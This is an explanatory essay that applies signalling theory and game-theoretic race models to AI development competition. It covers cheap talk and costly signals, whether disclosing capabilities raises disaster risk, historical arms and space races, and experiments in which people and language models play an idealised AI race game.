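# Signalling and information in AI development races with winner-take-all payoffs

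## What is hidden in an AI race, and what does winner-take-all mean?

In an AI development race, companies or states compete to build more advanced artificial intelligence than their rivals, and to build it sooner. A developer knows how well its unreleased systems perform and how much testing it skipped, but its rivals, its regulators and the people its systems will affect mostly do not. Signalling theory, a part of game theory and economics, studies when a better-informed party can convince a less-informed one, and when its words and actions convey no information.

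Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, are each building a system that could put it far ahead of everyone else. Alder has a slight edge. Birch's managers want to know how capable Alder is and how much effort it puts into safety rather than speed. They also want to know Alder's intentions, such as whether it would slow down if Birch did and how it would treat a beaten rival. Alder's managers want to know the same things about Birch.

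Capability is a characteristic of Alder, at least over the short span of a race, and so are its intentions if they are reasonably stable. Game theorists call a private characteristic like these a player's type. Safety investment, however, is a choice, which Alder can change next week.

A developer's progress, capabilities and intentions all matter to its rivals. Physicists on the Manhattan Project did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. For AI, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two firms have more trouble sustaining a slower pace when each can hide its internal capabilities until deployment. The leader's intentions matter in the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between states. A laggard close behind a highly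 adversarial leader cuts corners to gamble for advantage, but when hostility is moderate, it leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up.

### Speed against safety

Hidden safety investment matters mainly because safety work uses people and money that could have produced a less constrained system sooner. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain that a careful company curates its data, tests its systems, studies their likely social effects and sometimes delays a release. These delays hurt a company most when arriving first brings lasting advantages, such as customers who find switching inconvenient or early access to scarce hardware and researchers. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that such advantages do not always exist, and that late entrants can free-ride on the leader's research and enter a market they understand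 better. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models the trade-off between safety and speed, building on an earlier race model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each developer has a capability x and chooses a safety investment s between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is x − s, so each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. If the developer wins, s is also the probability that its system works without causing a disaster that harms every player.

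That assumption is crude because a system that reliably does what its users want is also a better product, and the subtraction does not account for safety work that helps in the race. The players in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model are states competing for a military technology, so reading them as Alder and Birch is an interpretation. It assumes that companies weigh winning against disaster in roughly the same way, and that neither company can add much capability during the race.

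### Talk, cost and proof

Alder could announce that it is strong, careful, or both. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when it takes no resources to make and nobody can check it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example from the Soviet missile programme. In October 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that his country's factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". This was false. By 1961, when the United States learned the true figures, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the same month as the boast, the Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik into orbit. Khrushchev could have made his boast however many missiles he had, but the Soviet Union could not have launched Sputnik without a working rocket.

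Soviet leaders hoped the boast would make Americans believe they were far behind and give up the race. Instead, it helped push the United States to build missiles faster, though how much is hard to say because the US Air Force had its own badly inflated estimates. Cheap talk can also inform when the speaker and listener want some of the same things. Wolton (2018), in *Signaling in the Shadow of Conflict*, notes that in all the models where talk alone lowers the risk of an arms race, the two sides have some common interest. Alder and Birch share an interest in avoiding a disaster, since it would hurt both.

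When their interests conflict, a listener does better to watch for costly signals than to rely on what the speaker says. A costly signal can be a sunk cost, which the speaker bears whatever happens next, or tied hands, a commitment that is costly only if the speaker later breaks it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is the standard demonstration that cost alone does not make a signal informative.

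Suppose an employer cannot tell workers who will produce 1 from workers who will produce 2. Education doesn't change what either type produces, but y units cost the more productive workers y/2 and the others y. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker who gets 1.5 units keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would earn without education. A less productive worker would keep only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they take the wage of 1 instead. Education therefore reveals each worker's type, and the employer's beliefs are correct. This is a separating equilibrium, and any threshold between 1 and 2 produces one.

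The same costs and the same threshold can also produce silence. Suppose half the workers belong to each group, and the employer treats a worker without education as an average one, worth 1.5. Now the productive worker who studies still keeps 1.25, but gets 1.5 for doing nothing. Nobody studies, the employer learns nothing, and no evidence ever turns up to correct the employer's beliefs. That is a pooling equilibrium, in which all types act alike. (Both groups actually fare better here than when education sorts them. Information has a price, and in this example the workers pay it.)

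In Spence's model, a signal can separate types only if it costs less for the type that wants to be recognised. Even then, the difference in cost may not be enough. If workers could buy only one or three units of education, for example, one unit might be cheap enough for everyone to buy and three too expensive for anyone, so education would not separate them.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is the usual test of whether such a pattern of acts and beliefs is consistent. Ohio State University's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, a set of teaching notes, gives it two conditions. First, every player acts as well as possible at each point, given their beliefs and how the others behave. Second, those beliefs follow from the others' behaviour by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, "whenever possible". The qualification is needed because Bayes' rule does not determine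 what to believe after an action that no type takes in equilibrium. This is why the pooling employer can keep an untested belief about educated workers.

Checkable proof works differently from both talk and expensive signals. If Birch can inspect Alder's test records and knows they are genuine and complete, it doesn't need to work out how much a careless company would have spent to look careful.

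### Why safety investment is harder to signal than capability

A worker's productivity in Spence's example exists before she enrols and persists after she graduates, whereas Alder can change its safety investment after sending a signal. Suppose Alder endows an expensive safety institute to convince Birch that Alder's s is high. Alder must still choose s for its next system, and it has all the same reasons to cut corners. The endowment costs the same whichever level Alder chooses. It might show that Alder is rich or, if caring about safety makes such gifts less painful, that Alder's managers care about safety. In the second case it signals a type, but it still doesn't commit Alder to a level of s.

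Outsiders have two ways to learn about a hidden choice, and the first is to infer it. If Birch knows Alder's type and what Alder stands to gain, it can work out Alder's best choice. In the version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model where each developer knows only its own capability, stronger developers choose more safety, so anyone who learned a developer's capability x could calculate its safety level s. Signals about capability or intentions can therefore provide indirect evidence about safety, but that evidence is only as reliable as the model that connects them.

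The other route is proof, which requires somebody to inspect what the developer has done. Tied hands require inspection too, because a large bond that a developer would forfeit for skimping gives it a new reason not to skimp only if somebody can catch it. A public demonstration like Sputnik does not help much either. If Alder shows the world a system that solves a hard problem, the world will learn that Alder is capable, but the feat would look the same whether Alder had done six months of safety testing or none.

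### Three meanings of winner-take-all

People call AI races winner-take-all to convey that coming first matters a great deal. The phrase combines three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that the loser gets nothing, that a small lead decides the race, and that offers the parties made each other beforehand don't change what the winner and loser receive.

Take the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues set the value of winning safely at 1 and the value of a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, the amount a developer loses by coming second. Alder's expected payoff is then

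s(Alder) × P(Alder wins) + (1 − η) × s(Birch) × P(Birch wins).

At η = 1 the second term vanishes and the loser gets nothing, which is winner-take-all in the strict sense. This assumption is harsher than it sounds, because a loser with a payoff of 0 is as badly off as in a disaster and so has no reason to care whether the winner's system is safe. A company that lost only its customers would still have employees and owners who wanted to avoid a catastrophe. The parameter η also combines different motives, since enmity can be high because of an old rivalry or because coming second is materially ruinous.

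Decisiveness, m, concerns the contest and leaves the prize alone. It measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning, through a logistic formula:

P(Alder wins) = exp(m × Alder's performance) / [exp(m × Alder's performance) + exp(m × Birch's performance)].

For a given m, the chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two performances. With a lead of 0.1, Alder wins with probability 0.60 when m = 4 and 0.88 when m = 20. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss regardless of performance. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the case Armstrong and colleagues assumed, in which the leader always wins.

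Low decisiveness means that luck still plays a large part, as when nobody knows which line of research will work. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of early nuclear research. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and it was unclear how much difference a little extra effort would make.

The prize and decisiveness have different effects, as an example shows. Alder has a capability of 1.0 and Birch 0.9, and both start with a safety investment of 0.5. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of real risk. Birch trails by 0.1, but if it cuts its safety investment to 0.3 while Alder changes nothing, it leads by 0.1.

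| Decisiveness (m) | Loser's payoff if the rival wins safely (1 − η) | Birch's expected payoff at s = 0.5 | Birch's expected payoff at s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The cut benefits Birch in only one of the four rows, where the loser gets nothing and a small lead nearly decides the race (m = 20). When luck plays a large part, Birch does better to stay careful even if the loser gets nothing. At m = 20, the loser's share has to be fairly large to make staying careful the better choice. A share of 0.6 is enough, but at 0.5 the cut would still benefit Birch slightly. The table shows only whether Birch is tempted to make the cut, because in a full equilibrium Alder would respond.

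An observer who sees Alder hurrying will find it hard to tell whether it is doing so because second place is worthless or because it thinks a month's lead will decide the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competing AI laboratories, has a similar difficulty. It treats the share of the prize and the sensitivity of the contest as separate quantities, but a single assumed level of racing determines only their product. The modeller therefore has to set the prize separately before fitting the sensitivity.

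The remaining sense of winner-take-all comes from the study of wars and crisis bargaining. Wolton considers one party that makes an offer to another, which can accept it or start a conflict. In a fixed-outcome conflict, the possible results do not depend on the offer. For example, when two countries fight over a province, the victor gets the province whatever either side proposed beforehand. In an offer-dependent conflict, at least one possible result depends on the offer, as when lobbyists fight a bill that parliament then either passes as drafted or drops. Winner-take-all is a special case of fixed outcomes. If a court would award a plaintiff either 30 or 70 regardless of the defendant's settlement offer, the outcomes are fixed but not winner-take-all, because neither side is left with nothing.

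Wolton proves that, in bargaining before a conflict, costly signals reveal nothing about the sender's cost of fighting when outcomes are fixed. Applying this theorem to Alder and Birch is an interpretation. It requires something to correspond to the offer, such as a proposed merger, a licence or a joint slowdown, and something to correspond to the fight if the other company refuses. A race with no bargaining stage doesn't fit his model, however much more the winner gets than the loser.

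Whether AI development is winner-take-all in any of these senses is an open question. Much writing on AI races assumes a finish line, but Askell and colleagues caution that companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, with no final winner.

### Revealed to whom?

In the race models, the modeller fixes who knows whose capability and then works out how much safety each developer chooses. Developers cannot choose what to disclose, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to later research. Signalling theory addresses that choice. Combining it with the race models raises the central question of whether competition for a decisive lead gives developers reasons to reveal their safety investment or to conceal it.

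Customers would presumably pay more for a safer system if they could recognise one, but Askell and colleagues doubt that they can, just as passengers cannot judge the software that flies their aircraft. A regulator wants to know Alder's safety level, s, because everyone bears the disaster risk. Birch wants to know it because, at a given capability, the more careful Alder is, the slower it moves. Alder may therefore want customers to think it careful and Birch to think it fast, but a public statement reaches both. A confidential inspection could let the regulator learn s without revealing it to Birch.

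## Does knowing where rivals stand make developers safer?

Armstrong and colleagues concluded from their 2013 race model that developers can become more dangerous as they learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. Ten years later, Emery-Xu and colleagues generalised the model and found that this holds only in some races. If luck plays a large enough part in who wins, making everyone's capability public is safer than leaving each developer to know only its own.

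Both results concern knowledge of capability. In neither model can Alder see how much Birch invests in safety before choosing its own level.

### Three states of knowledge

In both models, each developer first receives a random capability x, with every value between 0 and an upper limit μ equally likely. The developers then choose their safety investments at the same time. A higher μ makes capability matter more relative to skimping on safety, because cutting safety investment from 1 to 0 adds 1 to a developer's performance. If μ is 10, two developers' capabilities will usually differ by more than 1, so the weaker one cannot catch up by cutting safety. If μ is 0.5, cutting safety can make up for any gap in capability.

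The models differ from ordinary accounts of a race in treating knowledge as something to vary, and they compare three cases.

- **No information.** Developers do not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was.
- **Private information.** Each developer knows its own capability but not its rival's, as in a race between secretive laboratories.
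- **Public information.** Both developers know both capabilities, perhaps because researchers publish, spies succeed or somebody stages a demonstration.

Today's AI companies are somewhere between private and public information, since anyone can test a released system.

### How much safety each developer chooses

The algebra is simplest when decisiveness is infinite, so that the developer with the higher performance always wins. In equilibrium, no developer can gain by changing its safety investment slightly. Suppose Alder cuts its safety by a small amount ε. This lowers its expected payoff in the races it would have won anyway, because its system is less likely to work, but it also lets Alder win some races it would have lost. If both developers' safety is about s, a win is worth s to Alder and a loss is worth (1 − η)s, so turning a loss into a win gains it ηs.

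With no information, both developers choose the same s and each wins half the time, so the expected loss from the cut is ε/2. The chance that Birch was ahead by less than ε is about ε/μ, so the expected gain is ε × ηs/μ. Setting the loss equal to the gain gives s = μ/(2η).

With private information, a strong developer will probably win anyway, so it has more to lose by being careless. Suppose safety rises with capability at a constant rate, s = ax, and a developer with capability x cuts its safety by ε. It would have beaten a weaker rival anyway, and the rival is weaker with probability x/μ, so the expected loss from the cut is εx/μ. Because stronger rivals also put more into safety, performance rises by only 1 − a for each unit of capability. The cut therefore lets the developer overtake rivals who are up to ε/(1 − a) stronger, for an expected gain of ηs × ε/((1 − a)μ). The loss and gain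 are equal when a = 1/(1 + η), which gives s = x/(1 + η).

With public information, Alder knows exactly whom it has to beat. If Alder leads by Δ and chooses safety level s, Birch can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to Birch, while losing is worth (1 − η)s. The highest safety level Alder can choose without giving Birch a reason to overtake is where s − Δ = (1 − η)s, so s = Δ/η. Alder's strength affects this level only through its lead over Birch.

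None of these values can exceed 1, the maximum safety investment. The table gives the formulas and the average disaster risk when μ = 2 and η = 1, which means the loser gets nothing.

| What developers know | Safety investment at infinite decisiveness | Disaster risk at μ = 2, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(2η) | 0 |
| Their own capability | x/(1 + η) | 1/3 |
| Both capabilities | Leader: Δ/η | 5/12 |

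With no information, the formula gives s = 2/2 = 1, so there is no disaster risk. With private information, the stronger developer wins. The higher of two capabilities drawn between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the disaster risk is 1/3. With public information, a leader who is at least 1 ahead chooses full safety. The lead is smaller than that in three-quarters of pairs, where the disaster risk averages 5/9, so the overall risk is 3/4 × 5/9 = 5/12.

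### A wide gap calms the race, a narrow one inflames it

Disclosure has two opposite effects that these averages don't show. In an example with the same μ = 2 and η = 1, Alder has a capability of 1.5. If Alder knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety investment of 0.75 whoever it is racing.

Now both capabilities become public. If Birch's capability is 0.4, Alder sees that it leads by 1.1 and raises its safety to 1, since Birch cannot win even by abandoning safety. If Birch's capability is 1.2, Alder's lead is only 0.3 and its safety falls to 0.3. If their capabilities were equal, both developers would cut safety to 0 and disaster would be certain. At this capability level, disclosure makes Alder safer only when its lead exceeds 0.75.

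Whether disclosure raises risk on average depends on how often rivals turn out to be close in capability. With public information, a race is dangerous when the two developers are close, and the chance of that falls roughly in proportion to 1/μ as μ grows. With private information, a race is dangerous only when the winner is weak, which requires both developers to be weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μ². When μ is large, meaning that capability matters a great deal, most of the remaining danger therefore comes from close rivals who know they are close.

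| μ | η | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 1.44 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

All four rows assume infinite decisiveness. Public information doubles the risk in the last row but lowers it in the first. Armstrong and colleagues noted that it can lower risk when μ and enmity are both low. So even in the original model, openness is dangerous only under certain conditions.

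Emery-Xu and colleagues print one such condition, and it appears to contain an error. For μ of at least 1 + η, the disaster risk is (1 + η)²/(3μ²) with private information and η/μ − η²/(3μ²) with public information. Public information is therefore riskier when

μ > [(1 + η)² + η²]/(3η).

The published condition has (η + 1)³ where this derivation gives a square. At η = 1, the threshold is 5/3 with the square and 3 with the cube. In the worked example, μ = 2 lies between these thresholds, and public information is riskier (5/12 against 1/3). An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), also has the cube and credits the condition to Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas give the square. The error makes disclosure look safe in some races where it isn't, but under either version public information is riskier once μ is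 large enough.

Developers are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A developer in that position thinks it is as likely to be ahead as behind, so it has no special reason to take extra risks. Once developers learn their own capabilities, the weak ones have a reason to take them. Keeping developers ignorant is hard to turn into policy, since a company can hardly avoid finding out how good its own systems are.

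### What luck changes

Emery-Xu and colleagues let decisiveness, m, take any value, and whether private or public information is more dangerous then depends on m. In their main simulation, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is more dangerous only when m is above about 6. At that level, a developer with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

The reason is easiest to see when two developers have equal capabilities and know it. A small cut in safety then raises a developer's chance of winning by m/4 per unit cut. (Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same expression but describe it as the effect of changing m, when it is the effect of changing performance.) The gain from cutting safety by ε is therefore ε × (m/4) × ηs, and the loss is ε/2. The two are equal when s = 2/(ηm).

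With η = 0.9, equal rivals choose a safety investment of 0.11 when m = 20, 0.37 when m = 6, and full safety once m falls to about 2.2. As m falls, luck matters more, and the incentive that makes public information dangerous quickly weakens until it is no longer worth risking a disaster for a slight edge.

Developers respond more slowly to luck under private information. Much of the danger there comes from weak developers who don't know whether their rival is weak too. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that the typical gap between winner and loser is wide in this case, so a modest amount of luck barely changes anyone's chances or choices. With either kind of information, luck also adds danger directly, because it lets careless laggards win more often. The extra caution that luck encourages outweighs this danger sooner under public information. As m approaches 0, every developer chooses full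 safety whatever it knows.

### How large is the difference?

At the values in that simulation, public information raises the risk of disaster only modestly, and the increase does not keep growing with decisiveness (m). When m is infinite, the formulas give nearly equal risks, 0.4947 with private information and 0.4948 with public information. The difference can be larger at intermediate values. At m = 20, a direct calculation from the model's equations gives a risk of about 0.55 with public information. The risk with private information only rises with m, so it cannot be above 0.495 at m = 20, and the difference is at least five percentage points. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe in a note that the risk with public information declines mildly beyond m = 20.

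The numbers don't describe a real technology, though a difference of five percentage points in disaster risk would matter a great deal if they did. The difference can be larger elsewhere, as the row with μ = 3 shows. Other features of the race, such as the number of developers, affect the risk more than disclosure does. With μ = 2, η = 1 and infinite decisiveness, going from two developers to five raises the disaster risk as follows.

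| Developers | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With five competitors, it hardly matters who knows what. Each developer has a smaller chance of winning, so it gives up less by being careless, and the leader is likely to have somebody close behind. (Extra competitors are not always bad. With private information and a large μ they lower the risk, because it becomes less likely that every developer is weak, and only a weak winner is dangerous.)

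Another assumption is that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's, as when both test risky systems during the race. If the two count equally, the disaster risk with no information rises from 0.20 to 0.56 at μ = 1.44, η = 0.9 and infinite decisiveness. A developer then gets only part of the benefit of its own care but still loses just as much speed. In their simulations, the risk also rises in the private and public cases. Counting both developers' safety seems more realistic for AI, since a company in second place also trains and releases powerful systems.

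### Is the AI race decisive enough for openness to be dangerous?

Nobody has measured m for AI, so we don't know which side of the model's threshold the industry falls on. According to the 2022 draft, if developers can reach transformative AI by running known algorithms on more computing power, the one with more hardware can be fairly confident of getting there first. The race is then highly decisive, and the draft recommends that developers obscure their performance. If success instead depends on finding an unknown algorithm, a smaller laboratory might stumble on it, and publishing capabilities would make everyone more careful.

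The industry has features of both. Large computing budgets have produced fairly predictable gains, but it is much less clear that a lead in computing power today determines who will hold a decisive lead later. Developers' beliefs also matter more than the truth. In the model, everyone knows and agrees on m, but a real company that wrongly thinks a month's head start will decide everything has the same reason to cut corners as one that is right. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could itself raise the risk.

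In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that leading AI laboratories published capability results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to the original model's prediction. They suggest that even moderate uncertainty about the path of the technology can explain this, though simpler factors, such as the commercial value of a reliable product, can too. They also advise against changing one's views much because of any single model, including their own, and recommend testing its assumptions against real races.

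### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four episodes, one for each combination of a narrow or wide gap and private or public capabilities.

| Gap behind a capable leader | Capabilities private | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Space race: high risk |
| Wide | Missile race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

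The pattern fits the theory neatly, but the individual cases fit it less well. In the missile race, Khrushchev's boasts and inflated American estimates led the United States to think it was far behind. In the model's private-information case, a developer knows its own capability and has correct beliefs about how capable rivals tend to be. The United States instead misjudged one particular rival, and it wasn't actually behind. It learned in 1961 that it was well ahead but continued its build-up, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

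The space race is better evidence that a public demonstration can make a close rival hurry. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. After the launch he made it urgent, and less than four months later, in January 1958, the United States put up its own satellite, following a failed attempt in December. But in the model, haste also raises the risk of a disaster for both rivals, and the space race is weaker evidence of that. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it probably carried less risk than many other technology races, and the accident they cite, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, killed the crew but was not a disaster for both rivals. The missile race and the space race also involved the same two countries, in the same years, using closely related rockets, so it is partly a matter of choice to call the gap wide and hidden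 in one case and narrow and visible in the other.

South Africa ran a secret nuclear weapons programme from 1971, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy kept others from racing against it. Perhaps it did, but the capable leaders were the two superpowers, which had had nuclear weapons for decades and were in no danger of being overtaken. Secrecy may simply have spared South Africa sanctions or an attack.

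The Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant as an example of countries staying out of a race because they know they are far behind, but the treaty's rewards and threats could by themselves explain that restraint. Under the treaty, most countries give up nuclear weapons and get help with civilian nuclear technology, and members face international retaliation if they try to build a bomb. Argentina and Brazil also hold back, though Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that they have the technical ability to build weapons. The model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) matches the treaty more closely, because a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. There too, when the rewards of being ahead are high, the size of the gap determines whether the two can avoid a race.

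The atomic bomb is a fifth example, this time of rising decisiveness. By 1942 American scientists had narrowed down how much uranium a bomb needed and could forecast how long the work would take. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 percent of American national income by 1944. In 1945 the project went ahead with its first test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which his colleagues had calculated was very unlikely. Greater certainty about the technology may have encouraged the rush, but so did the world war. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it had become clear that Germany would lose the war. This counts against the theory, which predicts that a leader will be more careful when its rival is evidently weak.

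These episodes help illustrate what the terms mean, but they are a weak test of the model because its builders chose one example for each cell and nobody measured how much safety the countries gave up.

### Nobody in these models decides what to reveal

Because the modeller decides what developers know, Alder cannot hide a weakness, advertise a strength or mislead Birch about its safety investment. We can still work out from the models whether developers would prefer private or public information. In the earlier case with μ = 2, η = 1 and infinite decisiveness, suppose Alder knows its own capability but not yet Birch's. If Alder's capability is 2, it expects a payoff of 1 when capabilities stay private and 0.75 when they become public. At 1.5, the expected payoffs are 0.56 and 0.50, and at 1 or below they are equal. No developer in this example gains from a rule that makes everyone's capability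 public, and the strong ones lose. A strong developer is likely to win in either case, but under public information it has to give up a lot of safety whenever its rival turns out to be close in capability.

Alder might still reveal its capability if the choice were its own. A rule reveals both capabilities at once, whereas Alder could reveal only its own, and Birch would draw conclusions from Alder's silence as well as from its disclosures. Disclosure can also influence people outside the race. According to the 2022 draft, technology companies publish results partly because prestige helps them raise money, even though publication helps their competitors.

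States have both displayed and hidden their weapons capabilities. The American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 were public displays of strength, while the Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that were missing from most maps.

### People in a laboratory race

Experiments can test how people behave when they know where a rival stands. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The choices also paid a small immediate income.

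| Player's choice | Income if the rival plays Safe | Income if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. That risk equalled the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A loser always kept its round income.

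This race is close to fully decisive, since a lead of half a step is enough to take all 100 units, and players therefore have a strong incentive to get slightly ahead. If both players stay Safe for nine rounds, each earns 9 in income and half the prize, or 59. If one of them instead plays Unsafe once, it wins outright. Even in the 90 percent group, its setback risk is only 10 percent, and its expected payoff is about 99.

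Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Nor did their general willingness to take risks, which an earlier gambling task measured, predict their choices. (The experimenters added the 10 percent group later.)

The findings in the title come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. In the fullest statistical model, when the race was level and a player had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

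The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title implies. After a round in which both players had played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are associations. Players fall behind because their rivals have played Unsafe more often, so it is hard to tell whether they are responding to their position or to their rival's conduct.

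To explain the choices, they also built an evolutionary model, in which more profitable strategies spread through a population. It contains players who always choose Safe, players who always choose Unsafe, and two kinds of imitator who differ only in their opening move. With strong selection, Always Unsafe dominates when the maximum risk is 10 percent, the imitator that opens with Unsafe dominates at 60 percent, and the imitator that opens with Safe dominates at 90 percent. The model matches the broad pattern in the data, but it explains people's choices only loosely, because the best fit requires selection so weak that more profitable strategies barely spread.

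The experiment leaves the race models' main question open. In those models, developers who know everyone's position are careless when their rivals are close and careful when they are far apart, whether they are ahead or behind. The regression estimates a linear effect of a player's lead, so it can show whether being ahead differs from being behind but cannot detect greater carelessness when the lead is near zero. Also, a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster in the race models harms everybody.

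### Language models in the same race

In a second study, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven large language models play the same game and extended it to races of three, four and five players. Fernández Domingos and Han worked on both studies, so the two experiments are not independent.

Before interpreting any choices, Pham and colleagues tested the models' understanding of the game with 41 short questions on the rules, payoffs and state of the race. Models that recalled the rules well could still get the state of the race or the expected payoffs wrong. Supplying correct arithmetic changed some models' later choices, and so did relabelling the possible answers without changing the game. A model's Unsafe move may therefore reflect an arithmetic error rather than a preference for speed.

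The models had no common style of play. Some chose Unsafe equally often overall but reacted differently to the level of risk, the rival's last move or their own position. Adding players did not steadily raise or lower the rate of Unsafe play. That result is hard to compare with the effect of extra competitors in the race model, because adding players also changed the incentives. Each round, the companies divided a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed, and each Safe company paid 1. If every company played Safe, each earned 1 a round when there were two companies but lost 0.2 when there were five. Pham and colleagues describe their results as exploratory and confine them to the models and prompts they tested.

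In both studies, players saw nearly everything about their rival's past. The human participants' screens showed the rival's last choice, progress, and accumulated income and setback risk. The language models received the current state of the race and everyone's previous moves. Only the current choice stayed hidden until everyone had chosen. Rivals may have inferred something about a player's intentions from an Unsafe opening, but neither study varied whether they could see that first move.

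All players advanced at the same speeds, so nobody had a hidden capability to reveal. The computer reported each player's record of safe and unsafe choices truthfully and without charge. Nobody could send a message or a costly signal, refuse an inspection, or lie. To test the race models, an experimenter would have to give players different capabilities and reveal them to only some pairs. To test signalling, the experimenter would have to let players decide what to reveal.

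## Would a racing developer tell the truth about its safety investment?

Birch cannot see how much Alder invests in safety, but it may be able to see how well Alder's system performs. In one version of the race model, that is enough. When each developer knows only its own capability and the better performer always wins, a developer with capability x chooses a safety investment of x/(1 + η). Its performance is the remainder, ηx/(1 + η), so

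s = performance/η,

up to the maximum of 1. Anyone who knows the enmity η can then work out a developer's safety investment from its performance. In this race, better performance is therefore a sign of more safety.

The inference fails for an outsider who doesn't know η. Suppose a developer's performance is 0.5. If η is 1, its capability is 1 and it invests 0.5 in safety. If η is 0.5, its capability is 1.5 and it invests 1. A win by this developer carries an even chance of disaster in the first race and no risk in the second, yet its performance is the same. (In each race, both developers know η. If η were itself private, they might choose differently, and the formula would no longer hold.)

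When the developers know each other's capabilities, knowing η isn't enough to infer a developer's safety investment from its performance. Let η be 1 and Birch's capability 1.2. If Alder's capability is 2, it leads by 0.8, invests 0.8 in safety and performs at 1.2. If its capability is 1.5, it invests only 0.3 and again performs at 1.2. In both cases Alder invests as much in safety as it can without letting Birch overtake it, so its performance reveals only Birch's capability.

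The formula also assumes that the developer has made its equilibrium choice. Suppose a developer with capability 1 secretly cuts its safety from 0.5 to 0.2 when η is 1. Its performance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and an observer who trusts the formula concludes that its safety has risen to 0.8. Customers or regulators who used this estimate to reward safety would therefore reward the developer for cutting it.

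### Why every developer wants to seem careful

Alder could instead tell Birch how much it invests in safety. Whether Birch should believe the claim depends on what Alder gains by making it, which in turn depends on how Birch would respond.

Suppose Birch raises its safety investment by a small amount ε. In the races it wins, its system is more likely to work, which is worth ε × P(Birch wins). But it also loses some races it would have won. Its chance of winning falls by ε × m × P(Alder wins) × P(Birch wins), and each win turned into a loss costs it s(Birch) − (1 − η) × s(Alder). At Birch's best choice the gain and the loss are equal, so

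s(Birch) = 1/[m × P(Alder wins)] + (1 − η) × s(Alder),

again up to a maximum of 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not print this equation, but it follows directly from their payoffs.

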